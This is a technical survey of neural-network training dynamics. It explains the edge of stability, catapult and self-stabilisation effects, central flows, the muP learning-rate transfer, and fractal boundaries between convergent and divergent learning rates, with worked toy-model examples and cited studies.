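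They then trained the same network with η = 0.01, for which the limit is 200. When the sharpness reached 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, and the swings widened as they would on a quadratic. About 215 steps later, they were large enough to make the loss spike. On a quadratic the swings would have grown forever, but in the network they stopped growing. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over long periods.

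A further experiment showed that the learning rate was keeping the sharpness from rising. Cohen and colleagues trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off, then cut the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and levelled off at the new limit.

The pattern held in eleven small architectures, with both squared error and cross-entropy, and in a transformer trained on text and deep linear networks. With cross-entropy, though, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training, when the network has become confident. When training used momentum, the sharpness levelled off at the higher limit that the quadratic calculation gives.

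Training can avoid the edge, but it takes many more steps. When Cohen and colleagues trained a standard image network called VGG with almost infinitely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16. Resetting the learning rate at every step to 1 divided by the current sharpness, as textbooks recommend, also did worse than keeping it fixed at its initial value.

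### Why unstable training does not blow up

The two-weight network shows a simple version of the effect that stops the swings. With steps of ordinary size, c = w₁² − w₂² no longer stays fixed. Each step multiplies it by 1 − η²e², where e = w₁w₂ − 1 is the error. A small error hardly changes c, but large swings shrink it and so reduce the final sharpness, √(c² + 4). Large swings across the valley therefore move training towards its flatter part.

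Suppose the weights start at (4, 0.3), where the loss is 0.02, and η is 0.15, which makes the limit about 13.3. With very small steps, training would end at a sharpness of about 16. With η = 0.15, the error changes sign at every step and grows for nine steps, until the loss is about 2.5. Meanwhile, c falls from 15.9 to 12.1. The swings then shrink, and training settles where the sharpness is about 9.8.

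Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, had already found this in a wider version of the toy, and called it the catapult effect. Their simplest model has one input, n linear hidden units and a correct answer of 0. The output f and the neural tangent kernel λ, which here serves as a measure of curvature, obey two exact equations:

f ← (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

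λ ← λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

If the network is wide, f²/n starts out tiny, so λ hardly changes at first. But when ηλ is above 2, f grows until f²/n is no longer tiny. The second equation then lowers λ if ηλ is below 4 and raises it if ηλ is above 4. The next table shows what these equations give for a network of width 100 that starts with f = 1 and λ = 2.

| Learning rate | Phase | What the loss does | λ at the end |
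|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Lazy | Falls from 0.5 to zero | 1.97 |
| 1.5 | Catapult | Rises from 0.5 to 17.3 in three steps, then falls to zero | 0.15 |
| 2.5 | Divergent | Grows without limit | None |

The boundaries between the phases are 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, where λ₀ is the kernel at the start. (In some networks the boundary with divergence is fractal rather than a single threshold.)

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested these boundaries on networks with nonlinear units, including a large convolutional network trained on CIFAR10. The first boundary was in the right place, and just above it the loss rose briefly and the curvature fell, as in the model. The second was too low for ReLU networks, which could train with learning rates up to about 12/λ₀, three times the model's maximum, and nobody had derived the number 12. The linear model thus got the mechanism right but underestimated the range of learning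 rates over which it works. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) reports that linear networks trained on classification losses behave similarly under some conditions on the data.

A catapult also differs from the edge of stability. It happens once, near the start of training, and often leaves the sharpness far below the limit of 2/η, as in the two-weight run, where the sharpness finished at 9.8 and the limit was 13.3. In the 2021 edge-of-stability experiments, the sharpness stayed close to 2/η for thousands of steps. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, regard this difference as a weakness of the older toy models. They constructed another simple function on which gradient descent ends with the sharpness just below 2/η, and proved why.

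### Self-stabilisation

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) gives an explanation that does not depend on a particular toy model. In a valley whose walls are steeper in some places than in others, the loss at a distance x up the wall is higher than on the floor by about ½Sx², where S is the local sharpness. The slope of the loss therefore includes a term ½x²∇S, which points towards steeper walls, and a gradient step goes the other way, towards gentler ones. Because x is squared, this happens on both walls, so the effect adds up while the swings cancel out.

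The term comes from the third derivatives of the loss, and a quadratic approximation leaves it out. With it, two quantities are enough to follow the process. One is x, the displacement across the valley, and the other is y, the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η:

x ← −(1 + ηy) x

y ← y + η(α − βx²/2)

Here α measures how fast ordinary downhill movement raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. The process then runs in a cycle.

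1. While x is small, the sharpness rises by ηα per step.
2. When it passes the limit, y becomes positive and the swings grow exponentially.
3. When x is larger than √(2α/β), the sharpness begins to fall.
4. When it has fallen below the limit, y is negative, the swings shrink, and the cycle begins again.

After a change of variables, these become the equations ecologists use for predator and prey populations, which also rise and fall in turn. The equations also explain why the sharpness in the two-weight run ended so far below its limit. The floor of that valley is level, so α is zero there and nothing raises the sharpness again after the swings have lowered it.

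Damian and colleagues conclude that gradient descent roughly follows a constrained path, on which the loss falls as fast as it can without the sharpness exceeding 2/η. They compared a more detailed version of their equations with training runs of a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a two-layer transformer. The equations closely matched the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path, including the individual spikes. Some runs, especially those with a logistic loss, required a generalised version of the equations.

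The account covers only periods when a single eigenvalue is at the limit. In real runs, several eigenvalues usually reach the limit one after another, and the motion then looks much more chaotic. Damian and colleagues also assume progressive sharpening (α > 0) rather than explaining it.

### Averaging out the swings

The chaotic swings may not need a detailed description. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, asked only where the weights go on average. When they average the gradient over the swings, the part that points across the valley cancels, and the part proportional to x² remains. With one eigenvalue at the limit, the average path obeys

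dw/dt = −η [∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where σ² is the average of x². The result is ordinary descent on the loss with an added penalty on curvature, whose strength depends on the size of the swings. Nobody has to measure σ². Since the sharpness stays at 2/η, the penalty must exactly cancel progressive sharpening, and only one value does this: σ² = 2α/β. It is the square of the displacement at which the sharpness stops rising in the equations of Damian and colleagues. When several eigenvalues are at the limit, a matrix takes the place of σ², and similar conditions determine it.

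This equation, the central flow, makes numerical predictions that experimenters can check. Cohen and Damian's group ran it alongside gradient descent from the same starting weights on six architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and Mamba, a newer kind of sequence model. In one run, a vision transformer with η = 0.01, the largest eigenvalue reached the limit of 200 around step 2,900, and a second reached it around step 3,600. The central flow generally stayed close to the real weights, whereas the path of descent without the penalty moved far from them. The flow also predicted the variance of the swings and the smoothed loss curve. When one eigenvalue is at the limit, the smoothed loss is the loss on the valley floor plus σ²/η.

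The agreement is worse at higher learning rates, with ReLU units, with cross-entropy loss, and when spikes are very large. The derivation isn't rigorous, and computing the flow takes so much compute that the tests used small networks and datasets. Within those limits, the tests are unusually strict, because the theory has to reproduce the path through weight space as well as the final loss.

The central flow also separates two effects of the learning rate that are hard to tell apart in practice. A larger η moves the weights faster along their path and confines that path to flatter parts of the landscape. Because of the second effect, two learning rates can produce different networks even if both runs last long enough to fit the data. But the theory treats the loss as a black box, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, so it does not explain how limiting sharpness changes what the network learns.

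### Small batches

The noise from small random batches lowers the stability limit. Suppose that in some direction half the training examples have curvature 0 and the other half have curvature 2λ, so that the average is λ. With one random example per step, x stays the same half the time, and the other half it changes by a factor of 1 − 2ηλ. It can then shrink only if λ < 1/η, which is half the full-batch limit. If each step uses B independently drawn examples, the average of x² shrinks only if

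λ(1 + 1/B) < 2/η

With η = 0.1, the largest stable curvature is 10 for one example, 16 for four, and close to 20 for large batches.

In real networks, this effect has the same direction but follows no simple formula. Small batches and large learning rates both keep stochastic gradient descent in regions of lower sharpness. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) likewise reports that sharpness rises less with smaller batches and, especially when batches are small, with larger learning rates. However, Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that sharpness under stochastic gradient descent does not always settle at a fixed value, let alone one that they could calculate from the hyperparameters. Nobody has yet extended the central flow to random batches, and it isn't even clear that the weights fluctuate around a single smooth path.

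### Are flat minima better?

Many researchers have suspected that flatness explains why networks generalise. They argue that if the loss hardly changes when the weights move a little, it should also hardly change when new data shift the landscape a little. Small batches and large learning rates often improve generalisation, and both lead to flatter minima.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that ReLU networks have equivalent versions of arbitrarily high sharpness, so sharpness alone cannot explain generalisation. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves every output unchanged. As in the two-weight network, this rescaling can change the sharpness greatly, but both versions must generalise equally well because their outputs are the same. It can also make a valley look wide or narrow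 in a plot.

Despite this objection, flatter minima might still generalise better among those that training actually finds, because training does not pick at random among equivalent weights. Researchers have defined versions of sharpness that do not change under rescaling. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested several of these on image networks trained from scratch and on large image and language models after fine-tuning. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. It correlated instead with training settings such as the learning rate, which were associated with better or worse generalisation depending on the task. In several cases the sharper minima did better on data unlike the training data.

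We would expect this if the learning rate η affects sharpness and generalisation separately. In full-batch training, η practically fixes the sharpness at 2/η, so any benefit of a large learning rate will look like a benefit of flatness. Damian and colleagues did find better generalisation at large learning rates in one standard full-batch setting, but their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Lewkowycz and colleagues came closer to doing so. They trained a convolutional network at different learning rates, keeping the product of learning rate and number of steps constant. Its accuracy was about the same at all workable learning rates and was unrelated to curvature.

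Andriushchenko and colleagues note that methods designed to reduce sharpness during training can improve generalisation. This is better evidence that flatness helps than a correlation would be, although these methods may also change other things about the network. Flatness may help in some settings, but it is not a general explanation of why networks generalise.

### Why the best learning rate depends on width

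Width changes the landscape, so it can also change which learning rates work. A network with one input, n linear hidden units and one output shows how. Let its output for the input 1 be the sum of u_i v_i over all the hidden units, where the u's are the input weights and the v's are the output weights. If the output is wrong by e, a small gradient step changes it by about

−e (η_v Σu_i² + η_u Σv_i²)

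where η_v and η_u are the learning rates of the two layers. Under standard scaling the u's start with a variance of 1 and the v's with a variance of 1/n, so the two sums are about n and 1. Both layers share one learning rate η, and the error changes by a factor of about 1 − η(n + 1). The stability limit for η is therefore about 0.02 at width 100 and 0.0002 at width 10,000.

A smaller learning rate prevents the blow-up, but then the first layer learns almost nothing, so no single learning rate suits both layers. At width 10,000, changes in the input weights account for only about a ten-thousandth of the change in the output.

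The maximal update parameterisation (μP) gives each layer its own scaling. In this example, the v's start with a variance of 1/n², η_v is η/n, and η_u is ηn. Each of the two terms in the brackets is then about η, so both layers contribute equally, and the limit is η = 1 at every width. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives rules for networks in general, for both stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, a widely used method that adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients.

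| Weights | Starting variance | Learning rate, SGD | Learning rate, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | Same at every width | ηn | η |
| Hidden layers | 1/n | η | η/n |
| Output layer | 1/n² | η/n | η/n |

Standard scaling uses a variance of 1/n for the output layer and the same η everywhere. Transformers also need their attention scores scaled differently.

Yang and colleagues trained transformers of different widths on a small set of Wikipedia text, with a range of learning rates at each width. The best learning rate shifted as the networks got wider under standard scaling, but stayed nearly the same under μP. In a similar test with fully connected networks on CIFAR10, the best rate under standard scaling changed by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. With μP, the best rate at width 128 was still the best at 8,192. The widest transformers also did better under μP than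 under standard scaling, even when standard scaling used its own best learning rate. The toy model suggests that these differences arise because standard scaling leaves some layers almost untrained. Measurements on the transformers confirmed that different parts of them changed at very different speeds.

For a larger test, they tuned a network of 40 million weights and used its settings to train a version of the language model GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. The comparison is imperfect because the rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention and lower numerical precision. Still, it shows that settings from a network 168 times smaller can work well.

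Settings that control regularisation, such as weight penalties, do not carry over in this way, because the right amount also depends on the amount of data. Transfer to deeper networks is less reliable too, and *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes continuing disagreement about it. The same paper cites a large study by Everett and others that questioned μP's assumptions about how weights and activations line up during training, and found a different scaling that worked at least as well.

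### Why transfer works at ordinary widths

The theory behind μP is about networks of infinite width, which leaves a puzzle that Yang and colleagues pointed out. If a small network were close to the infinite limit in every respect, it would perform as well as a large one, and nobody would need to train the large one. Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate nearly stops changing at a modest width while the loss keeps improving as width grows. They observed this in their experiments but could not explain it.

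Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gave the first proof for a simple case. In a linear network with several layers, the best learning rate after a given number of steps approaches a constant above zero as the width grows under μP, but not under standard scaling. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) points out that the proof keeps the input and output layers fixed at their starting values. It therefore doesn't cover training of the layers whose imbalance caused the problem in the toy model.

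Two other findings apply to nonlinear networks. Sho Yaida showed that under μP the largest terms in the equations for the network's outputs do not depend on width. The smaller terms do, and over a long run they can add up and shift the best learning rate. Others have measured the sharpness directly and found that it hardly varies with width under μP. This fits with the edge of stability, because if networks of all widths have the same sharpness at the same stage of training, they should reach the limit 2/η at the same learning rates. But nobody has derived this constant sharpness across widths for realistic networks, and *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer* still lists a general proof of transfer as an open problem.

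### Why does sharpness rise at all?

The largest gap in these explanations is the cause of progressive sharpening. Progressive sharpening brings training to the stability limit and keeps it there, but both self-stabilisation and the central flow assume it without explaining it. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2021, "We do not know why progressive sharpening occurs," and the central-flow paper still calls it theoretically unexplained.

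Simple models offer several possible reasons. In the two-weight network, the curvature across the valley grows with the size of the weights. With small steps, a run that starts at (0.5, 0.5) increases its weights to fit the data, and its sharpness rises from 0.75 to 2. But a run that starts at (2, 2) shrinks them, and its sharpness falls from 11 to 2. A lazy run from (10, 0) hardly changes its sharpness, which is consistent with Cohen and colleagues' finding that wider networks sharpen less. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists proofs and calculations of progressive sharpening for two-layer linear networks and for models quadratic in their weights, and links the effect to feature learning.

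*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves it for a very small nonlinear network, provided that the learning rate is at least 0.9 and the starting weights lie in narrow ranges. The cause is different there. The sharpness rises because some of the classifier's scores move towards zero, where its predictions are least confident and its logistic loss is most curved.

These are how-possibly explanations, and they disagree on the cause. None of them accounts for the 350-fold rise that Cohen and colleagues measured in VGG. Known regularities could help us choose between them. According to *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics*, sharpness rises more in deeper networks and with more training examples, so a good explanation should predict both effects and their sizes. The two-weight network can be extended to more layers, but it has only one training example, so it cannot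 show why the amount of data matters.

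## Does the result of training depend smoothly on the hyperparameters?

On a quadratic loss, training converges when the learning rate is below a threshold and diverges when it is above it, and a small change in the rate makes a small change in the result. Neural networks sometimes behave similarly enough that engineers can map the hyperparameter loss surface with a few dozen runs and interpolate between them. But near the edge of divergence, the surface can be so rough that training converges at one learning rate and diverges at another that differs only in the tenth decimal place.

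### A fractal boundary in a network of 272 weights

A fractal is a shape that shows new detail however far one zooms in. The best-known example, the Mandelbrot set, comes from starting with z = 0 and repeatedly replacing z with z² + c. If c is −1, z alternates between −1 and 0 forever. If c is 1, z runs through 1, 2, 5, 26 and on towards infinity. When c can also be a complex number, its possible values fill a plane. The values that keep z bounded form the Mandelbrot set, and the boundary of this set is a fractal.

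Gradient descent also repeats one calculation many times and can settle down or diverge, depending on the learning rate. Sohl-Dickstein (2024) described this similarity in a blog post and looked for fractals in neural network training. He reported his findings in a short paper, *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024).

Sohl-Dickstein's network has 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 units and one output, which makes 272 weights. The inputs, the correct answers and the starting weights are all random numbers from a bell curve. In the baseline experiment, the hidden units use tanh, there are 272 training examples, and full-batch gradient descent on squared error runs for 500 steps (1,000 in some cases). Each layer has its own learning rate. Each pixel of an image stands for one pair of learning rates, and he trained the network once per pixel, always with the same starting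 weights and data. He coloured the pixel blue if training converged and red if it diverged.

An image of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels takes almost 17 million training runs. He made about fifty such images for each experiment, doubling the magnification of the boundary each time, until the differences between neighbouring learning rates were too small for the computer's numerical precision. New detail kept appearing across more than ten orders of magnitude in scale.

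Sohl-Dickstein then repeated the experiment with ReLU units, with a deep linear network trained on 16 examples, with random batches of 16 examples, and with a single training example. In the last of the six conditions, he changed the axes to the mean of the starting weights and a single learning rate for both layers. The boundary was fractal every time. He had expected the noise from random batches to blur the fine structure, and was surprised that it didn't.

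One can measure how rough a boundary is by covering it with square boxes of side ε and counting them. If the number of boxes grows as ε^(−D) as ε shrinks, D is the fractal dimension. Halving ε doubles the number of boxes for a smooth curve, so D is 1, and quadruples it for a solid area, so D is 2. Sohl-Dickstein estimated D for each of the fifty or so images in a zoom and took the median. Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, reports these medians as 1.17 to 1.98, with 1.55 for random batches, which means that halving ε multiplies the number of boxes by about 2.9.

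These numbers describe the regions he chose by hand to zoom in on, and he warns that the images are therefore a biased sample. Some stretches of the boundary cannot be fractal. For instance, if the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, only the output layer trains. The problem is then linear regression, and an exact formula describes how training proceeds.

Sohl-Dickstein found fractal structure only at the boundary where training becomes unstable, not among the settings where it works comfortably. He thinks the structure still matters because the best settings typically lie close to that boundary. Some programs tune hyperparameters by following the slope of the final loss downhill, which leads them towards the boundary. On a fractal, the slope at one point is almost useless for predicting the loss a little further on, and he suggests this is why such programs often perform poorly.

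### A ripple is enough

Training even a small network involves hundreds of interacting weights, so it is natural to blame this complexity for the fractal. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, showed that a single weight will do. He started from the loss x², which is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl, and added a ripple of height a and wavelength ℓ:

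L(x) = x² + a cos(2πx/ℓ)

Without the ripple, training converges for every learning rate below 1 and diverges for every rate above 1. With a = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.1, Liu tested up to 2³² evenly spaced learning rates between 0 and 1.5, running 1,000 steps from x = 1 each time. He counted the pairs of neighbouring rates where one run stayed bounded and the other diverged. A single threshold would give one such pair however many rates he tested, but the count grew as N^0.996, almost in proportion to the number of rates N. The exponent is again a fractal dimension, but it lies between 0 and 1 because it describes a set of points on a line.

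Liu found that the dimension depends on the ripple's roughness, a/ℓ². The dimension is zero for gentle ripples and rises abruptly near a/ℓ² = 1/(2π²), or about 0.05, where the loss stops being convex. A ripple of wavelength 0.1 would reach this threshold at a height of only about 0.0005.

However, the ripple doesn't make runs diverge at learning rates below 1, which would have worked without it. Its slope never exceeds 2πa/ℓ, so the quadratic dominates far from the minimum. The fractal must therefore lie above 1, where some runs that would have diverged without the ripple stay bounded for a thousand steps. When Liu multiplied x² by the ripple instead of adding it, so that the ripple grew with distance from the minimum, he found many boundaries at rates below 1 as well.

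Liu cannot say why non-convexity has this effect. He also points out that the fractal dimension doesn't measure how wide a range of learning rates is affected. A boundary can be extremely intricate but so narrow that nobody would hit it by accident.

### A small transformer

Torkamandi's own experiment instead used a model closer to the ones people use. He trained a small decoder-only transformer, the design behind most chatbots, to predict the next character in the works of Shakespeare. The model had two layers and 95,973 weights, and he trained it with Adam in batches of 256. One axis of his images was the learning rate of the attention layers and the other was the learning rate of everything else. As in the earlier work, every run used the same starting weights and data.

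The images show a stable region with a ragged border. He examined one part of the border at resolutions from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹¹ and estimated its dimension to be between 1.96 and 1.98 at every resolution. His estimates for two other parts were about 1.82 and 1.56. Histograms of how well the runs converged also looked nearly the same at every scale.

This makes it harder to dismiss the fractal boundary as a quirk of random data or plain gradient descent, but it is weaker evidence than the original images. Torkamandi considered the original test of convergence inadequate and replaced it with a stricter one. A run's final loss had to be steady, below 0.4 times its starting value, and at least 0.1 below its early level. A stable but slow run could fail this test, so parts of the boundary may separate good runs from mediocre ones rather than convergent runs from divergent ones.

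The high dimensions are also ambiguous, because random speckle has a dimension of 2 and rounding errors can produce speckle when learning rates differ by only 10⁻¹¹. Torkamandi lacked the computing power to test larger models or a wider range of hyperparameters, and he leaves open whether large language models have such boundaries.

### Chaos in the two-weight network

Images can suggest a fractal but cannot prove that the detail goes on forever. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, supplied proofs for a toy model whose loss is ½(uv − y)². With one number for each of u and v and a correct answer of y = 1, this is the two-weight network again. They found exactly how large a learning rate it can tolerate from almost any starting point. Let s = w₁² + w₂² and e = w₁w₂ − 1, both taken at the start, and let

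Q = s + √(s² − 16e)

Training then converges if η is below the smaller of 1 and 8/Q, and fails if η is above it. (For other values of y, the 1 becomes 1/|y| and 16e becomes 16ye.) The 1 comes from the 2/η limit at the flattest points on the valley floor. The 8/Q term is new and accounts for how far from the valley training begins.

When training starts at (3, 1), s is 10 and e is 2, so Q is about 18.25 and the critical learning rate is about 0.438. The next table shows one run with a learning rate just below this value and one with a learning rate just above it.

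| Step | Weights, η = 0.4 | Loss | Q | Weights, η = 0.5 | Loss | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | 2 | 18.2 | (3, 1) | 2 | 18.2 |
| 1 | (2.20, −1.40) | 8.32 | 17.4 | (2, −2) | 12.5 | 20 |
| 2 | (−0.08, 2.19) | 0.70 | 11.3 | (−3, 3) | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | (0.95, 2.15) | 0.55 | 9.2 | (12, −12) | 10,512.5 | 580 |

Both runs begin with a large jump in the loss, so the loss after one step does not show which run will succeed, but Q does. No step can raise Q if it starts below 8/η, or lower it if it starts above. This threshold is 20 for the run at η = 0.4, which settles near (0.58, 1.72), and 16 for the run at η = 0.5, whose loss is above 10¹¹ after the fourth step.

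In one sense, this hyperparameter loss surface is simple. Apart from exceptions with zero probability, every learning rate below 0.438 reaches zero loss and every rate above it fails. But near the threshold, it becomes unpredictable which zero-loss solution training finds. Runs from (3, 1) with learning rates of 0.40, 0.42 and 0.435 end at points with sharpness 3.3, 2.0 and 2.8. Liang and Montúfar prove that if the starting weights are picked at random from any region that touches the boundary, however small, the final sharpness can fall anywhere in the full range from its minimum of 2 up to 2/η.

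The reason is easiest to see for a run that starts exactly on the boundary, where Q = 8/η. It stays there, and if z stands for the learning rate times the error, each step replaces

z with z³ − 3z

where z always lies between −2 and 2. If we write z as 2 cos θ, the new value is 2 cos 3θ, so every step simply triples the angle. Suppose two runs start with angles that differ by a billionth of a degree. After twenty steps the difference is about 3.5 degrees, and a few steps later the two runs have nothing to do with each other. Runs that start just inside the boundary follow this motion for a while before they settle, so tiny differences at the start decide where they end up.

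Tripling the angle stretches the range of z to three times its length and folds it back onto itself, so every value between −2 and 2 has three different predecessors. Liang and Montúfar call this folding and use it to prove that the number of distinguishable runs of N steps grows at least as fast as 3^N. Such exponential growth is one of the usual definitions of chaos.

### How a penalty makes the boundary fractal

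Despite the folding, the boundary between convergence and divergence for the two-weight network is smooth almost everywhere, because the folding happens along the boundary, and the surface where Q = 8/η maps onto itself. Adding a penalty on large weights, (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²), removes the minima with very large weights but also makes the boundary fractal.

For example, suppose η = 0.4, the correct answer is 0, and training starts with w₁ = 10 and w₂ extremely small. Without a penalty, each step multiplies w₂ by about −39, and training diverges no matter how small w₂ was. With λ = 0.1, each step also shrinks w₁ by about 4%. After 37 steps, w₁ is below 2.22 and w₂ begins to shrink too. If w₂ was small enough at the start, it is still small at that point and training converges. The penalty therefore adds a long, thin spike to the region of convergence, extending to arbitrarily large weights.

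Folding then copies the spike. Any starting point that lands in the spike after one step also converges, and because of the folding, three separate regions can lead there in one step, nine in two steps, and so on. The boundary therefore has spikes of every size. Liang and Montúfar prove that, after accounting for the problem's symmetries, three smaller copies of the boundary cover all of it. In an example with y = 0.5, they estimate its dimension as 1.249. Their proof that the infinite spike exists covers only a correct answer of 0, but they see the same shape for other values.

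With small enough steps, training goes to the nearer of the two remaining minima. But near the boundary, it is hard to predict which one training will find, because some starting points lead to the nearer minimum and others to the farther one, even within arbitrarily small regions.

These proofs show that a departure from convexity does not always produce a fractal. The two-weight landscape has a saddle and two valleys, so it is not convex, yet without a penalty its boundary is smooth almost everywhere. Liu's rule therefore holds for his ripples but not in general.

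Liang and Montúfar's results also seem to conflict with Sohl-Dickstein's deep linear network, which had a fractal boundary without a penalty. The important difference is probably in the data. A linear network with one hidden layer reduces to Liang and Montúfar's problem if it has a single training example, so its boundary should be smooth for almost all starting weights. Sohl-Dickstein's linear network had sixteen examples, and his experiment with a single example used tanh units. He also varied two learning rates, while Liang and Montúfar varied the starting weights, but this can't explain the conflict. In their toy model, a change of units turns two learning rates into a single rate with different starting weights and a different correct answer, so the theorem covers that case as well. Repeating his experiment with a linear network and a single example wouldn't require a large computer,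 and it would be a good test of whether the theory explains his images.

Liang and Montúfar extend their results to networks with many inputs and outputs, but only for starting weights that let each mode evolve independently, much as in Saxe's solution. They rely on experiments for more realistic cases. They trained a three-layer ReLU network on two classes of CIFAR10 for 5,000 steps, using the same starting weights with many learning rates. At moderate rates, the final sharpness followed a smooth curve close to 2/η. At larger rates, it jumped from one learning rate to the next and took almost every value below 2/η. In another experiment, they varied the starting weights and found fractal patterns in the final loss. These appeared with and without a penalty, so the penalty doesn't cause them in a network with nonlinear units.

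### A smooth bowl near the best settings

Engineers look for the hyperparameters that give the lowest final loss rather than exploring the boundary where training diverges. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) studied the loss surface near that minimum. They trained a language model with 33 million weights on web text, fine-tuned the language model DeBERTaV3 to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained the image network ResNet18 on ImageNet. They ran each task 1,024 times with random settings for five to eight hyperparameters, including the learning rate.

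In their theory, the average score near the best settings should be a quadratic function of the hyperparameters. Individual runs should scatter around this average in a bell curve of constant width, because their starting weights and data order are random. Lourie and colleagues call the resulting distribution of scores a noisy quadratic.

A thousand points were too few to map a bowl in eight dimensions, so they tested what the bowl implies for random search. The settings whose loss is within Δ of the minimum fill an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √Δ. If d of the hyperparameters affect the result, the ellipsoid's volume, and so the chance of hitting it at random, is proportional to Δ^(d/2). Halving the gap to the best possible loss therefore takes about twice as many runs if d is 2, and four times as many if d is 4. Random noise blurs this relationship in a way they can calculate.

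Observed scores better than a certain threshold fitted the prediction very closely. These scores came from 44% of all runs for the small language model, 57% for DeBERTaV3 and 34% for ResNet18. The bowl around the optimum therefore takes up between about a third and somewhat more than half of the search space.

To check the noise separately, Lourie and colleagues took eight ResNet18 hyperparameter settings, from very good to very bad, and retrained each 128 times. The error rates followed a bell curve for all but the worst setting, and the spread was constant at about 0.12 percentage points for the better ones. Results varied much more for bad settings, as one would expect closer to the edge of instability.

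This is strong evidence about the distribution of scores, but only indirect evidence about the shape of the surface. A surface covered in fine ripples could produce the same distribution as a smooth bowl if the ripples were no larger than the noise. Lourie and colleagues also chose the threshold by eye, as the loosest one that gave a good fit. The figures of 44%, 57% and 34% therefore depend partly on judgement, though hardly enough to explain such close agreement in three different tasks.

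Huang and Li (2023) also found well-behaved surfaces in an older and much broader survey, *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models*, which mapped about 1,500 surfaces from more than 11 million combinations of settings. Neighbouring settings usually gave similar results. Most surfaces had a single important valley whose floor flattened towards the best settings. Surfaces for choosing a network's architecture were more rugged and had considerably more local optima.

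Only about a tenth of these surfaces come from neural networks, and none from transformers. The rest come from methods such as decision trees. Huang and Li also evaluated settings on coarse grids placed in promising regions, so they would have missed both the boundary where training starts to diverge and any structure finer than the grid. They acknowledge these limits, but argue that any dips between the grid points are unlikely to be deep, given how smooth everything else was.

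### Do the findings conflict?

These results don't contradict each other, because the studies looked at different parts of the surface. Sohl-Dickstein zoomed in on the boundary, while Lourie and colleagues analysed only the better scores, a contrast they point out themselves.

The good fit is still in some tension with Sohl-Dickstein's claim that the best settings tend to lie near the edge of instability. If they lay inside the fractal region, a search near the optimum would keep running into failures, and a smooth bowl would fit the scores poorly. The good fit suggests that in these three tasks the fractal region is either narrow or some distance away, and it could easily be both. People usually search learning rates on a logarithmic scale, where half of the critical rate counts as close to the edge, but that rate may still be far outside a thin fractal border.

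Another difference is that every pixel in Sohl-Dickstein's and Torkamandi's images comes from the same starting weights, whereas the bowl describes an average over random ones. Averaging can smooth out a sharp threshold. In the two-weight network, the critical learning rate is 0.438 for a start at (3, 1) but 0.424 for a start at (3, 0), so at a rate of 0.43 the first run converges and the second diverges. If we draw the starting weights at random, the share of runs that converge falls gradually as the learning rate rises, although each starting point has a sharp threshold.

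The same should happen to a fractal boundary if its fine details change place with the starting weights, which seems likely. Averaging images like Sohl-Dickstein's over many starting weights would test this, but none of these studies did so. The test would need a bounded score, such as the error rate or the share of runs that converge, because a few diverging runs can make the average loss infinite.

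The size of the models is the hardest difference to assess. The most convincing fractals come from a network of 272 weights trained on random numbers, while the smooth bowls come from networks with millions of weights trained on real data. Large networks may have smoother surfaces, but these studies can't show it because their resolutions differ so much. The 1,024 runs of the small language model, spread over six hyperparameters, amount to about three values for each, which is too coarse to reveal a fractal. Sohl-Dickstein used 4,096 values for each of his two learning rates and then zoomed in fifty times, so his study was too narrow to reveal a bowl.

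In the toy model, the final loss is perfectly regular below the critical learning rate, while the final weights are chaotic. A large network's final loss could likewise be a smooth, bowl-shaped function of the hyperparameters even if the solution that training reaches is unpredictable. Liang and Montúfar's ReLU network behaves somewhat like this at high learning rates, where its final sharpness is erratic, although its final loss can also depend sensitively on the starting weights.

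### What one can predict

Knowing the settings more precisely helps less near a fractal boundary than near a smooth one. Suppose we know a point in a plane of settings only to within ε and have to guess which side of the boundary it lies on. The chance of a wrong guess shrinks as ε^(2 − D), where D is the boundary's dimension. For a smooth boundary, where D = 1, making ε ten times smaller reduces the errors by a factor of 10. It reduces them by a factor of 5.6 for the boundary with dimension 1.249, and by only about 5% for the roughest part of Torkamandi's border. Lowering the learning rate to move away from the boundary is far more useful.

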